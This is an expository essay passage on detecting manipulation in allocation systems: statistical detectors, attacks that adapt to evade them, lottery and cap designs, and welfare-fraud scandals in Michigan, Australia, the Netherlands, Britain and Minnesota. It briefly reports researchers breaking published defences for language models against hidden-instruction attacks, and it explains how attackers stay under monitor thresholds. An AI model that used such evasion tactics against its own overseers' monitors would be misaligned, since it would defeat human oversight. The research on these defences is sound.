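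In one attack, false sensor readings made the water in a tank seem lower than it was. The tank would overflow once the readings were 0.3 metres too low. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented overflows with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, or eight to nine a day.

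Another attack made the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. The detector only delayed this attack. An undetected attacker reached the dangerous level in under three minutes when the detector used a simple model of the plant's chemistry, and in more than five when it used the best model. The delay helps only if someone uses it, for example to test the water by hand.

The results for household electricity were worse. Mashima and Cárdenas used six months of readings from 108 customers and calculated the most that a fully informed thief could steal each day. With false-alarm rates of about 5%, undetected theft would have cost the utility 38% of its revenue with the best detector and 77% with the worst. The loss was 62% with CUSUM but only 43% with a much simpler rule that compared each day's average with the customer's lowest daily average in the past four weeks.

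CUSUM probably did well on the tank because a simple equation predicts the water level from the pumps and valves. Household electricity use depends on things no equation predicts, such as when a family does its laundry. The chart therefore had to tolerate so much ordinary variation that a thief could hide most of the stolen electricity in it. Benefit claims are probably more like household electricity use than the tank's water level, so an attacker could still steal a lot if the detector were the only limit.

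### Detectors that failed once attackers adapted

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting such inputs and defeated all of them, mainly by using software to search for alterations that fooled both the model and the detector. The most resistant of the ten methods used randomness, which forced the attacker to make larger changes.

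After that, researchers increasingly expected anyone proposing a defence to test it against an adaptive attacker, but such testing was not enough. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models, including some designed to stop instructions hidden in documents. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

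Mashima and Cárdenas went through this cycle themselves. They noticed that attacks on their best detector left an unnatural pattern, in which each error closely resembled the next, and added a test for it. The new test could catch all the original attacks. They then changed the attack to alternate between no understatement and one twice as large as before, which evaded the new test and stole almost as much.

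Recent work on detection in physical systems offers more modest guarantees. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) assumes no particular attack strategy, but it proves a low rate of missed attacks only for attacks above a minimum size. *OT-DETECT* (Das and Ganguly, 2026) proves bounds on both false alarms and detection delay for a CUSUM-type method. The proof assumes that normal and attacked data differ by more than a set margin, and a careful attacker would try to stay within that margin.

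Training on adaptive attacks helps somewhat. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained a forecasting model on false data designed to stay below a detector's threshold, which reduced the error from such attacks by up to 10%. Keeping the model secret may not help much, since attacks they built without any access to it caused at least 33% more error than a standard attack that worked in small steps using the model's internals.

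### Making an undetected attack worth less

If detectors can't be relied on to stop informed attackers, designers can change the allocation rule. Jecmen and several colleagues proposed one way of doing this for conference reviewing in 2020, before their experiments on finding collusion. The organisers set a cap q on the chance that any one reviewer gets any one paper. Software then chooses the probabilities F(r, p) that maximise

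Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), with every F(r, p) ≤ q,

where S(r, p) is the usual matching score. It also respects the normal limits on workload, and then draws an actual assignment at random with those probabilities. In their tests, a cap of 50% kept more than 90% of the best possible total score.

The cap works whether or not anybody detects the collusion. With a cap of 50%, two people who planned to review each other's papers would both succeed at most about one time in four, if the draws were independent. The cap is much weaker against a large ring, because nine friends with a 50% chance each could still fill all three reviewing places on a paper. A cap of 10% would bring the expected number of friends reviewing the paper below one, but it would also keep many honest experts away from the papers they know best.

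A cash programme could use a similar lottery to soften its cut-off. In Colombia, lowering a family's score from 49 to 47 raised its chance of qualifying from 0% to 100%. If the chance had instead fallen steadily from 100% at a score of 42 to 0% at 52, the same lie would have raised it only from 30% to 50%. But a family that honestly scored 46 would have had a 60% chance instead of a guaranteed place, giving it a reason to lie. A lottery also does nothing against large lies, such as those in the 45,000 records that all scored 31.

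In *Combating Collusion Rings Is Hard but Possible*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2022) studied a different restriction, which forbids short cycles. If A reviews B's paper and B reviews C's, then C may not review A's. They found that a standard assignment method typically produces many short cycles. Avoiding them is NP-hard even in some restricted cases, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In some realistic settings, though, an assignment without short cycles always exists, and they report that their fast approximate method works very well in practice.

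AAAI's ban on swaps after mutual bids is a narrower version of this idea. A full ban on short cycles would also stop rings of three, but it would block more reviews between honest specialists who are the best judges of each other's work. A rule that covers one conference at a time also would not prevent colluders from returning the favour at another conference a few months later.

Some allocation rules come with a guarantee that holds even when part of the demand is false. Ghuge, Singla and Wang (2025), in *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation*, consider requests that arrive one at a time for resources with fixed budgets, as in online advertising. Each resource has a price, which the software updates as follows:

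price = starting price × exp(δ × (amount used so far − amount expected by now)).

With a budget of 10,000 units and a tolerated loss of 10%, δ is about 1/1,000. Running 1,000 units ahead of schedule would multiply the price by 2.7, and running 3,000 ahead would multiply it by 20. Many false requests would therefore raise the price sharply before the resource runs out. Ghuge and colleagues prove that the result stays close to the best possible for the honest requests, provided these follow a statistical pattern. If an attacker chose every request and the budget was small compared with the number of requests, no rule that had to decide immediately could guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best result.

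The guarantee also requires large budgets, so it would not help much with allocating donated livers. The other difficulty is that a false claimant has to pay the price, and a welfare programme can't charge its claimants. It could raise the required level of need instead, but people who lie about their need could then overstate it further.

Caps on what each claimant can receive are easier to introduce. Novissi paid only about $10 every two weeks for each voter ID, so anyone stealing a large sum would have needed many IDs. Caps matter most where some accounts are much bigger than others. Mashima and Cárdenas estimated that, without a detector, an attacker would need to hack about 10,000 randomly chosen meters to match the losses reported in studies of electricity theft, but only about 100 if the meters belonged to the largest customers. But an attacker who can invent identities can collect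 the capped amount for each one, and honest people with unusually large needs receive too little.

Independent verification addresses the source of the problem. In the grid example, suppose the attacker can't alter a set of meters whose readings are enough to determine the whole state. False data of the form Hc would have to be zero on all of those meters, which forces c to be zero, so the attack is impossible. The simulated grid with 1,122 meters has 299 unknowns, so protecting 299 well-chosen meters, about 27% of the total, would be enough. Conversely, Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any 824 of the meters can always construct an undetectable attack.

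For a benefits programme, the equivalent of a protected meter is a wage record obtained directly from an employer. Such checks cost money, delay payments and give officials more private data. They may also show that someone is cheating without showing who. Electricity companies have this problem with balance meters, which measure the total supplied to a group of customers. If the total exceeds the sum of the customers' own readings, somebody may be stealing, but the difference doesn't identify the thief.

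The designer can also make the monitor less predictable. Mashima and Cárdenas suggest adding randomness so that an attacker never knows the detector's exact state. Game theorists model this as a contest in which the designer moves first and the attacker responds. The designer can reveal the probability of each threshold as long as the one chosen at random stays secret.

Suppose a monitor flags any claim more than three standard deviations above the expected amount. An attacker who knows this will claim three standard deviations extra. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be two or four, the attacker can safely take two, or try for four and get nothing half the time. Both choices yield two on average, and any penalty for being caught makes the gamble worse. If honest claims are normally distributed, randomizing the threshold raises false alarms from 1.35 to 11.4 per 1,000 honest claims.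 A fixed threshold of two would limit the attacker to the same gain but produce 22.8 false alarms per 1,000.

The software has to draw a new random threshold for every claim, because attackers could otherwise find the threshold by submitting small test claims. As a result, two honest people with identical claims would sometimes get different treatment, which would be hard to defend at an appeal.

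### The reply from the monitoring side

Supporters of close monitoring can reply that an attacker who has to stay under a limit must give up most of the possible gain. Without monitoring, the invented procurement organisation could place all 1,200 of its kidneys out of order each year. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, it can add only 33 to its usual 120. Urbina and colleagues make the same point about industrial plants, where an attacker must imitate normal behaviour to stay undetected and so does less damage. The grid attack is an exception, because false readings of the form Hc can be as large as the attacker likes.

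Small undetected gains can add up if many people take them. Fifty-five organisations like the invented one could together place an extra 1,815 kidneys out of order in a year. A second chart on the national total, with the same settings and a fixed baseline, would limit the combined excess to about 245, because random variation partly cancels out in the total.

Many attackers also don't adapt to the detector. The people behind Colombia's copied records and impossible scores don't seem to have expected anyone to check. Mashima and Cárdenas expect their detectors to perform much better than their worst-case figures against thieves who don't know the algorithm.

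Field evidence of this kind is more realistic than the simulations and test plants behind much of the security researchers' case, but it is seriously biased toward crude schemes, because they are the easiest to find. Attackers also don't need much skill if somebody else has done the difficult part. According to an FBI bulletin cited by Mashima and Cárdenas, hacked smart meters were costing one American utility hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and people with only moderate computer knowledge could probably reprogram the meters using cheap tools and software from the internet. Those thieves had beaten the meters, not necessarily a statistical detector, but people could share instructions for evading a detector in the same way. A monitor that caught only careless thieves would raise the same number of correct alarms however many careful ones there were.

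## The case for protecting people who are wrongly flagged

A false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time, but it can also leave a household without income. People who live on benefits often have no savings, so a stopped payment can put them behind on the rent within weeks. Courts, public inquiries and welfare-rights groups have examined several failures of this kind, and much of what they recommend amounts to saying that an alarm should prompt an inquiry without stopping the payment.

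In the earlier example, 4,500 alarms were right and 19,900 were false. Suppose each claim pays $100 a week and a check takes four weeks. Paying everyone flagged during the check would send $1.8 million to cheats, and the programme might recover some of it. Stopping those payments would withhold about $8 million from honest people.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system used fixed rules, not machine learning, to compare claimants' reports with employers' records. One rule divided the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly among the weeks in that quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore seem to have hidden earnings.

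A mismatch opened a fraud case automatically. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the person no longer checked. People who didn't reply within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no human had reviewed. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and collected the money by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Some people faced penalties as high as $100,000.

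The scale of the error emerged after claimants sued and the agency reviewed its own decisions. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong too. Together that is about 44,000 people or cases wrongly marked as fraud. (Some of them may still have received too much money by mistake.)

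The state repaid about $21 million. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle the class action.

### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, also used data matching and no machine learning. The software compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If the person couldn't produce payslips or didn't respond, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

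This method goes wrong whenever income is uneven. For example, suppose a hypothetical benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been due only A$150, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing and both sets of records are accurate.

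Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by contacting employers. At its peak, the scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. The government added a 10% penalty in many cases, hired debt collectors and took people's tax refunds.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that averaged income could not by itself establish one claimant's debt. The court did not decide how much each person owed, so Robodebt has no exact false-alarm rate. Some people who later got refunds had probably been overpaid. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, which reported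 in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had known of doubts about the scheme's legality. The claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

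### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a part in the Dutch case, but much of the harm came from what officials did after an alarm. The tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Other alarms came from ordinary investigations of childminding agencies, in which officials treated every parent who used a suspect agency as a suspect.

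The mismatch behind a case could be trivial, such as a missing signature or no proof that the parents had paid their share of the fees. But the authority often stopped payments immediately, and because it read the law strictly, it reclaimed a whole year's benefit over an error of a few hundred euros. It also refused payment plans to parents it labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so they could have to repay tens of thousands of euros at once.

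Complaints, press reports and official inquiries gradually exposed the problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the payments of 232 families in a single investigation. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later.

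The state now pays each recognised victim at least €30,000. About 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. These figures count people whom the authority treated unjustly, not wrong alarms. A parent who had been overpaid €200 and had to repay €10,000 was a victim even though the alarm was right. Making the detector more accurate would not have helped that parent, who needed a proportionate penalty.

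### The SyRI judgment

While the childcare scandal was still unfolding, a court in The Hague ruled on another Dutch system, called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how public bodies such as the tax authority, municipalities and the police supplied data to a central foundation, which replaced names with codes and compared the combined records with a secret list of risk indicators. The foundation then restored the names in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the welfare ministry. One published example of an indicator was two people who lived together but had reported different addresses.

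Six campaign groups, including a trade union, sued the state. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, though it accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that it made sense to use new technology for it. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, and nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their records or reported them as a risk. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

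The government had kept the risk model secret, even from parliament and the judges, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid it, a worry security researchers share. The court answered that it could not verify that the intrusion was justified because of this secrecy.

The judgment is final because the government didn't appeal, but it came from a lower court and concerned only the SyRI law. The judges did not decide whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision under data protection law, and it is still unknown whether the system used machine learning. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a similar system could survive a legal challenge if the government explained it better. They add that the state probably lost little by giving up SyRI, because the system had never found much fraud.

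### What EU law requires

The question the SyRI judges left open has since become more important. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The restriction may therefore still apply to a benefits agency that adds an official who nearly always agrees with the software.

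The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for software that meets its definition of AI. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of such systems must manage the risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An authority that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell the people concerned that it is being used. They can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

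The Act's treatment of fraud detection is less clear. Its exemption for AI that detects financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring, but the entry on benefits doesn't mention fraud. A model whose alarms lead an agency to stop or reclaim a benefit probably counts as high-risk. An agency could argue that a model that only selects claims for review falls under the Act's separate exemption for preparatory work. But that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and scoring each claimant's risk of fraud usually involves profiling.

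Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, and MiDAS might too, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If so, people wrongly flagged in two of the three scandals would have to rely on older protections, such as the GDPR and the ordinary duty to prove a debt.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council have since agreed to move the date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. Authorities that already have a system in use by that date have until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design before then.

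### Who gets flagged in Britain

The AI Act does not bind Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is expanding its use of machine learning. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of a model that picks which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews look for underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. DWP says staff will make all decisions.

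A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. In his or her answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no group figures and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, though it may lead to one.

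DWP has published more about an older model, which scores requests for advances. An advance is a loan for people who can't pay their bills before their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness over the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups to staff, and how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral.

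The first two columns of figures below are DWP's. The last is an estimate of how likely each group was to be referred wrongly, which DWP did not publish. If R is a group's relative chance of referral, C is the relative chance that a referral is correct, and p is the share of correct referrals in the comparison group, the estimate is

R × (1 − Cp) / (1 − p).

It uses 15% for p. That would be about right if 5% of requests were fraudulent, since DWP says the model is 2.9 times better than random selection.

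| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct | Wrongly referred (estimate) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

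People aged 55 to 65 were the worst affected. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP treats a higher referral rate as reasonable if the referrals are also more often correct. By that test the model worked well for people under 25. But an honest 20-year-old was still about 1.6 times as likely as an honest 40-year-old to face a check. This conflict is partly mathematical. As the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017, the rates defined earlier are tied together by

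f = d × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision,

where f is the false-alarm rate, d the detection rate and b the base rate. Suppose a monitor has the same precision (18%) and detection rate (90%) for two groups, but manipulation is twice as common in the second, at 1% instead of 0.5%. The false-alarm rate is then about 2% for honest people in the first group and 4% in the second. No imperfect monitor can equalise all three measures when the base rates differ, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

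The measurements also have gaps. If staff wrongly refuse some groups more often than others, the model's referrals of those groups will look more accurate than they are. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but promised to retrain the model. Rights groups read similar evidence very differently. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes consistent, statistically significant bias in the advances model and disparities in several pilot tools. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal DWP analysis had found differences by age, disability, marital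 status and nationality. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee decided that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning.

The IMA, Britain's watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, closed its inquiry into the nationality gap in August. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA saw classified information from DWP and was assured by it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most obvious form of discrimination, the one the Dutch tax authority practised. But a model can still treat nationalities differently if it uses other facts that vary with nationality, such as how long someone has lived at an address. The published referral rates are better evidence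 of whether this happens than the list of inputs.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard", and the EU's rules also rely heavily on it, but its record is mixed. In Michigan, human involvement roughly halved the share of fraud findings that were wrong, but the error rate was still very high, at 44%. In the Dutch case, staff reviewed the applications that the model scored highest, but the model's output didn't include a reason for the score.

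Data from Poland measure deference more directly. From 2014, Polish job centres used a fixed questionnaire score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could overrule the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Staff may have sincerely agreed with some of the results, but it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire was right more than 99% of the time.

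Experiments suggest that people don't defer to advice just because it comes from software. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In one study, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants, whom the researchers tested soon after the childcare scandal, did not.

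Reviewers can catch a computer's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could also see other information about each family, which they had used to make decisions before the software was introduced.

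Working conditions probably explain the difference between the hotline and the Polish job centres. Reviewers can correct a score when they have enough time, the authority to disagree, and evidence beyond the score itself. Ugale (2026) similarly argues in *Bias in the Loop* that people predictably over-rely on scores when they make decisions under pressure, and that agencies should test how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

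DWP has taken one sensible precaution against reviewers deferring to its model. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record DWP published in December 2025, states that reviewers see no risk score and aren't told that a model made the referral. They also receive a mix of high-risk and control cases. This should prevent them from following the score, though a reviewer who expects most referrals to be fraudulent could still be biased against all of them.

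However, blinding cannot fix careless review. Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* summarises an audit of the cases of 225 people whom the US Social Security Administration had considered for penalties. Auditors found errors by staff or systems in 168 cases, or 75%. The cases were not about AI, and the errors may not all have changed the outcome, but the result suggests that human decisions need auditing too.

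### The officials' reply

Officials reply that undetected fraud also harms people, such as honest claimants who lose their place in a fixed-budget programme to cheats. The *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) puts overpayments at 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion in a year, although that includes honest mistakes. The rate for Universal Credit is 8.5%, down from a peak of 14.7% in 2021–22.

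They also argue that targeted checks are kinder than the alternatives. DWP used to make every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance, which delayed payments to everyone who had run out of money. Under the current system, honest people whom the model flags get their advance a median of one day after asking, though some may wait much longer. Others typically get it the same day. A blanket stop, like Minnesota's pause on payments to some healthcare providers, holds up many more honest claims.

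This is a good argument for targeting, but the evidence that the model itself prevents large losses is weak. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That averages at most £1.7 million a year, in a programme that lends £800 million. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* points out that only a small fraction of the fall in advance fraud came from the model, and DWP has not disclosed what the model costs.

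The rule that an alarm should not stop a payment also suits some benefits better than others. A programme that keeps paying a weekly benefit during a four-week check risks four payments, but one that pays an advance risks the whole amount, which a thief using a stolen identity will not repay. A check before payment is therefore easier to defend for an advance, provided that it stays quick.

For continuing payments, DWP has moved toward the rights groups' position. According to BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, a senior official told MPs that the department had stopped suspending claims during these checks, after complaints from claimants and politicians. The department still expected better targeting to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, so it evidently didn't think the savings depended on suspending claims during checks.

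An inquiry can do harm even if payments continue. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman whose claim DWP repeatedly reviewed, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. One account can't show how common this is, but it suggests programmes should limit how often they review the same person without new evidence.

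MPs have criticised DWP for both kinds of failure. Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers* (2026) describes a February report in which the Public Accounts Committee found it unacceptable that auditors had qualified the department's accounts for almost four decades because of fraud and error. The committee also promised in the report to keep watching how DWP resolves the cases of carers it had wrongly pursued for debts.

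## How many alarms are right, and where to set the threshold

Any programme that checks claims can fail in both the ways MPs criticised at DWP. The best threshold depends on how many alarms are right, how much a right alarm saves and how much harm a wrong one does. People in Minnesota have been arguing about all three since the autumn of 2025.

### Minnesota's checks before payment

Medicaid is the American public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. It pays the clinics, care agencies and drivers that serve them, so the claimants are mostly businesses. In October 2025, as concern about fraud grew, Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, ordered checks on claims for 14 high-risk services before the state paid them. The state's Department of Human Services (DHS) lists autism therapy, night supervision and transport to medical appointments among the 14.

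DHS gave Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, a one-year, $2.3 million contract to do the screening. The tests described in Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) are mostly written rules and searches for excessive billing, though Optum calls the process AI-enabled. One test looks for services billed for more than 24 hours in a day, and another for claims without an authorisation. AI software helped analysts turn the state's policies into database queries.

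The checks run in two-week cycles. Optum takes about five days to test the claims, and state staff take about five more to review each flagged claim, according to the state's Medicaid director (Connolly, 2026, *House Human Services Committee Hearing*). Staff can then release the claim, ask for case notes or refer it to the department's inspector general, who investigates possible fraud.

In December, DHS delayed payments to every provider of the 14 services to make time for the first reviews. Providers said the delay surprised them, interrupted payrolls and left patients without care (Minnesota Reformer, 2026). By February, Optum and DHS were processing 100,000 claims a cycle. In the first cycle, the state had denied more than 70 claims, under 0.1% of the total, and flagged none for fraud. DHS expected to catch more fraud as the system matured.

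Optum flagged far more than the state denied. The company gives these figures for its first two rounds in Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026):

| | 31 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests run | 14 | 28 |
| Claim lines flagged | 6,453 | 12,281 |
| Value of flagged lines | $231,426 | $2,672,017 |
| Providers rated high priority | 2 | 8 |
| Providers rated medium priority | 6 | 174 |

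Dividing the denials by the flags would not give the monitor's precision, because a claim can contain several lines. The number of flags nearly doubled between rounds, but so did the number of tests, so the rise is poor evidence of more manipulation. Some flags were also redundant, because the state's ordinary software had already marked 1,642 of the December lines, about a quarter, for denial.

### Flags, broken rules and fraud

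Optum also tried its tests on $9.4 billion of payments that the state had already made for services from January 2022 to October 2025. Payments worth $52.3 million, or 0.6% of the total, broke a clearly stated policy. For another $1.7 billion, Optum considered the policies missing or vague, and clearer rules might have stopped some of those payments. An addendum later cut the $1.7 billion figure to just over $1 billion, according to a correction in FOX 9's *DHS Audit*. Autism services made up $703 million of that, according to Washington Examiner's *‘Third-party’ auditor investigating Minnesota fraud received millions in state Medicaid funds*. Optum warned that neither total implied fraud.

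A flag means only that a claim matched one of the tests. A policy breach means the claim broke a written rule, for example because nobody obtained authorisation for a therapy session that a child really attended. Minnesota DHS's *Program integrity* explains that fraud requires intent, which law enforcement has to prove. Some frauds raise no flag. A driver who bills for a ride that never took place but fills in every form correctly may pass all of Optum's tests.

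Criminal charges give a much smaller figure. Minnesota DHS (2026) reports that prosecutors had alleged about $25.65 million of Medicaid fraud in the state by December 2025. This understates the total because cases take a long time to build, and prosecutors charged another 15 people in May 2026.

Optum's tests flagged more than 90% of the autism claims, so a flag is almost no evidence that any one claim was manipulated. If a test flags 90% of claims, the share of flagged claims that are manipulated can be at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, times the base rate, even if the test catches every manipulated claim. With a base rate of 20%, a flag would raise the probability of manipulation to 22% at most. The high flag rate is better evidence of a mismatch between the billing rules and the providers' habits than of manipulation.

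Optum also reported $165 million of "cost avoidance". This is the fall in payments for the 14 services between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, although FOX 9 described it as savings from denied claims. Some cheats may have stopped billing, but the state also closed one of the services at the end of October and delayed payments in December, so the fall doesn't show how much manipulation the checks prevented.

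People disagreed about what these numbers meant. Joe Schomacker, a Republican legislator, called the 90% "a disgusting number". American Experiment, a conservative think tank, complained in its *Optum fraud report* that words such as "vulnerabilities" were euphemisms for fraud. Connolly replied in Minnesota DHS's *Minnesota advances work on Medicaid anti-fraud systems* (2026) that the flags did not measure fraud, and that unclear policies or poorly trained providers might explain them. Legislators had trouble judging for themselves because DHS had blacked out the weaknesses that Optum found, to avoid helping fraudsters. Minnesota House's *Bill to release unredacted Optum report on Medicaid fraud moves forward* describes one member holding up a completely black page.

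A high rate of proper payments across Minnesota's whole Medicaid programme could hide a serious problem in the services Optum reviewed. Payments for those services average about $2.5 billion a year, roughly 12% of the state's Medicaid spending. A federal audit found that 97.8% of Minnesota's Medicaid payments in the 2025 reporting year were proper, and Georgetown CCF's *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026) uses this finding to question the federal government's case against the state.

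A second check caused the same confusion. Between January and May 2026, DHS re-examined about 5,600 providers of high-risk services through paperwork, background checks and unannounced visits. It sent disenrolment notices to 3,411 of them but referred only 59 (1.7%) to the inspector general. By 30 October, 3,896 providers had passed, including more than half of those that had received notices. Another 852 were appealing, and 709 had lost the chance to appeal. Federal officials presented the failures as evidence of widespread fraud. DHS answered that a provider can fail because of an incomplete form. The later passes support that point, but they don't prove that the remaining providers are honest.

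From the start of 2026 to October, DHS also referred 379 providers of high-risk services for possible prosecution. It relies on tips, audits and site visits as well as on Optum, so this total doesn't measure how many of Optum's flags were right.

The federal government has also applied its own alarms to Minnesota. In July, CMS (2026), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, held back $195.7 million linked to providers it considered high-risk based on their billing history and its data analytics. Minnesota DHS complains that CMS will not share its criteria or evidence, so the state cannot check the alarms or act on them. In November, CMS also refused to reimburse more than $112 million (MPR News, *Trump administration denies Minnesota more than $112M in Medicaid reimbursements*, 2026).

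### From costs to a threshold

Two officials could agree that most flagged claims are honest and still disagree about whether to flag them. Let p be the probability that someone manipulated a claim, L the loss that an alarm prevents if so, and C the cost of the alarm if the claim is honest. An alarm is worth raising when

p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (L + C).

Suppose checking a manipulated claim saves $3,000 after the cost of the check, and checking an honest claim costs $240 in staff time. The alarm threshold is then a manipulation probability of 240/3,240, or about 7%. The programme should therefore check a claim with a 10% chance of being manipulated, even though nine out of ten such claims are honest.

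Suppose the check also delays the payment, and the delay costs an honest claimant $2,000 in late fees, missed rent or lost work. C rises to $2,240, and the threshold rises to 2,240/5,240, or about 43%. An official would flag the 10% claim if counting only the agency's costs, but not if also counting the claimant's.

The loss prevented matters just as much. If the agency could recover half the money after paying it, L would fall to $1,500, and the two thresholds would rise to 14% and 60%. The threshold is also higher for small claims. The average line that Optum flagged in January was worth $218, so if checking one cost $240 and saved that amount, the threshold would be 52%.

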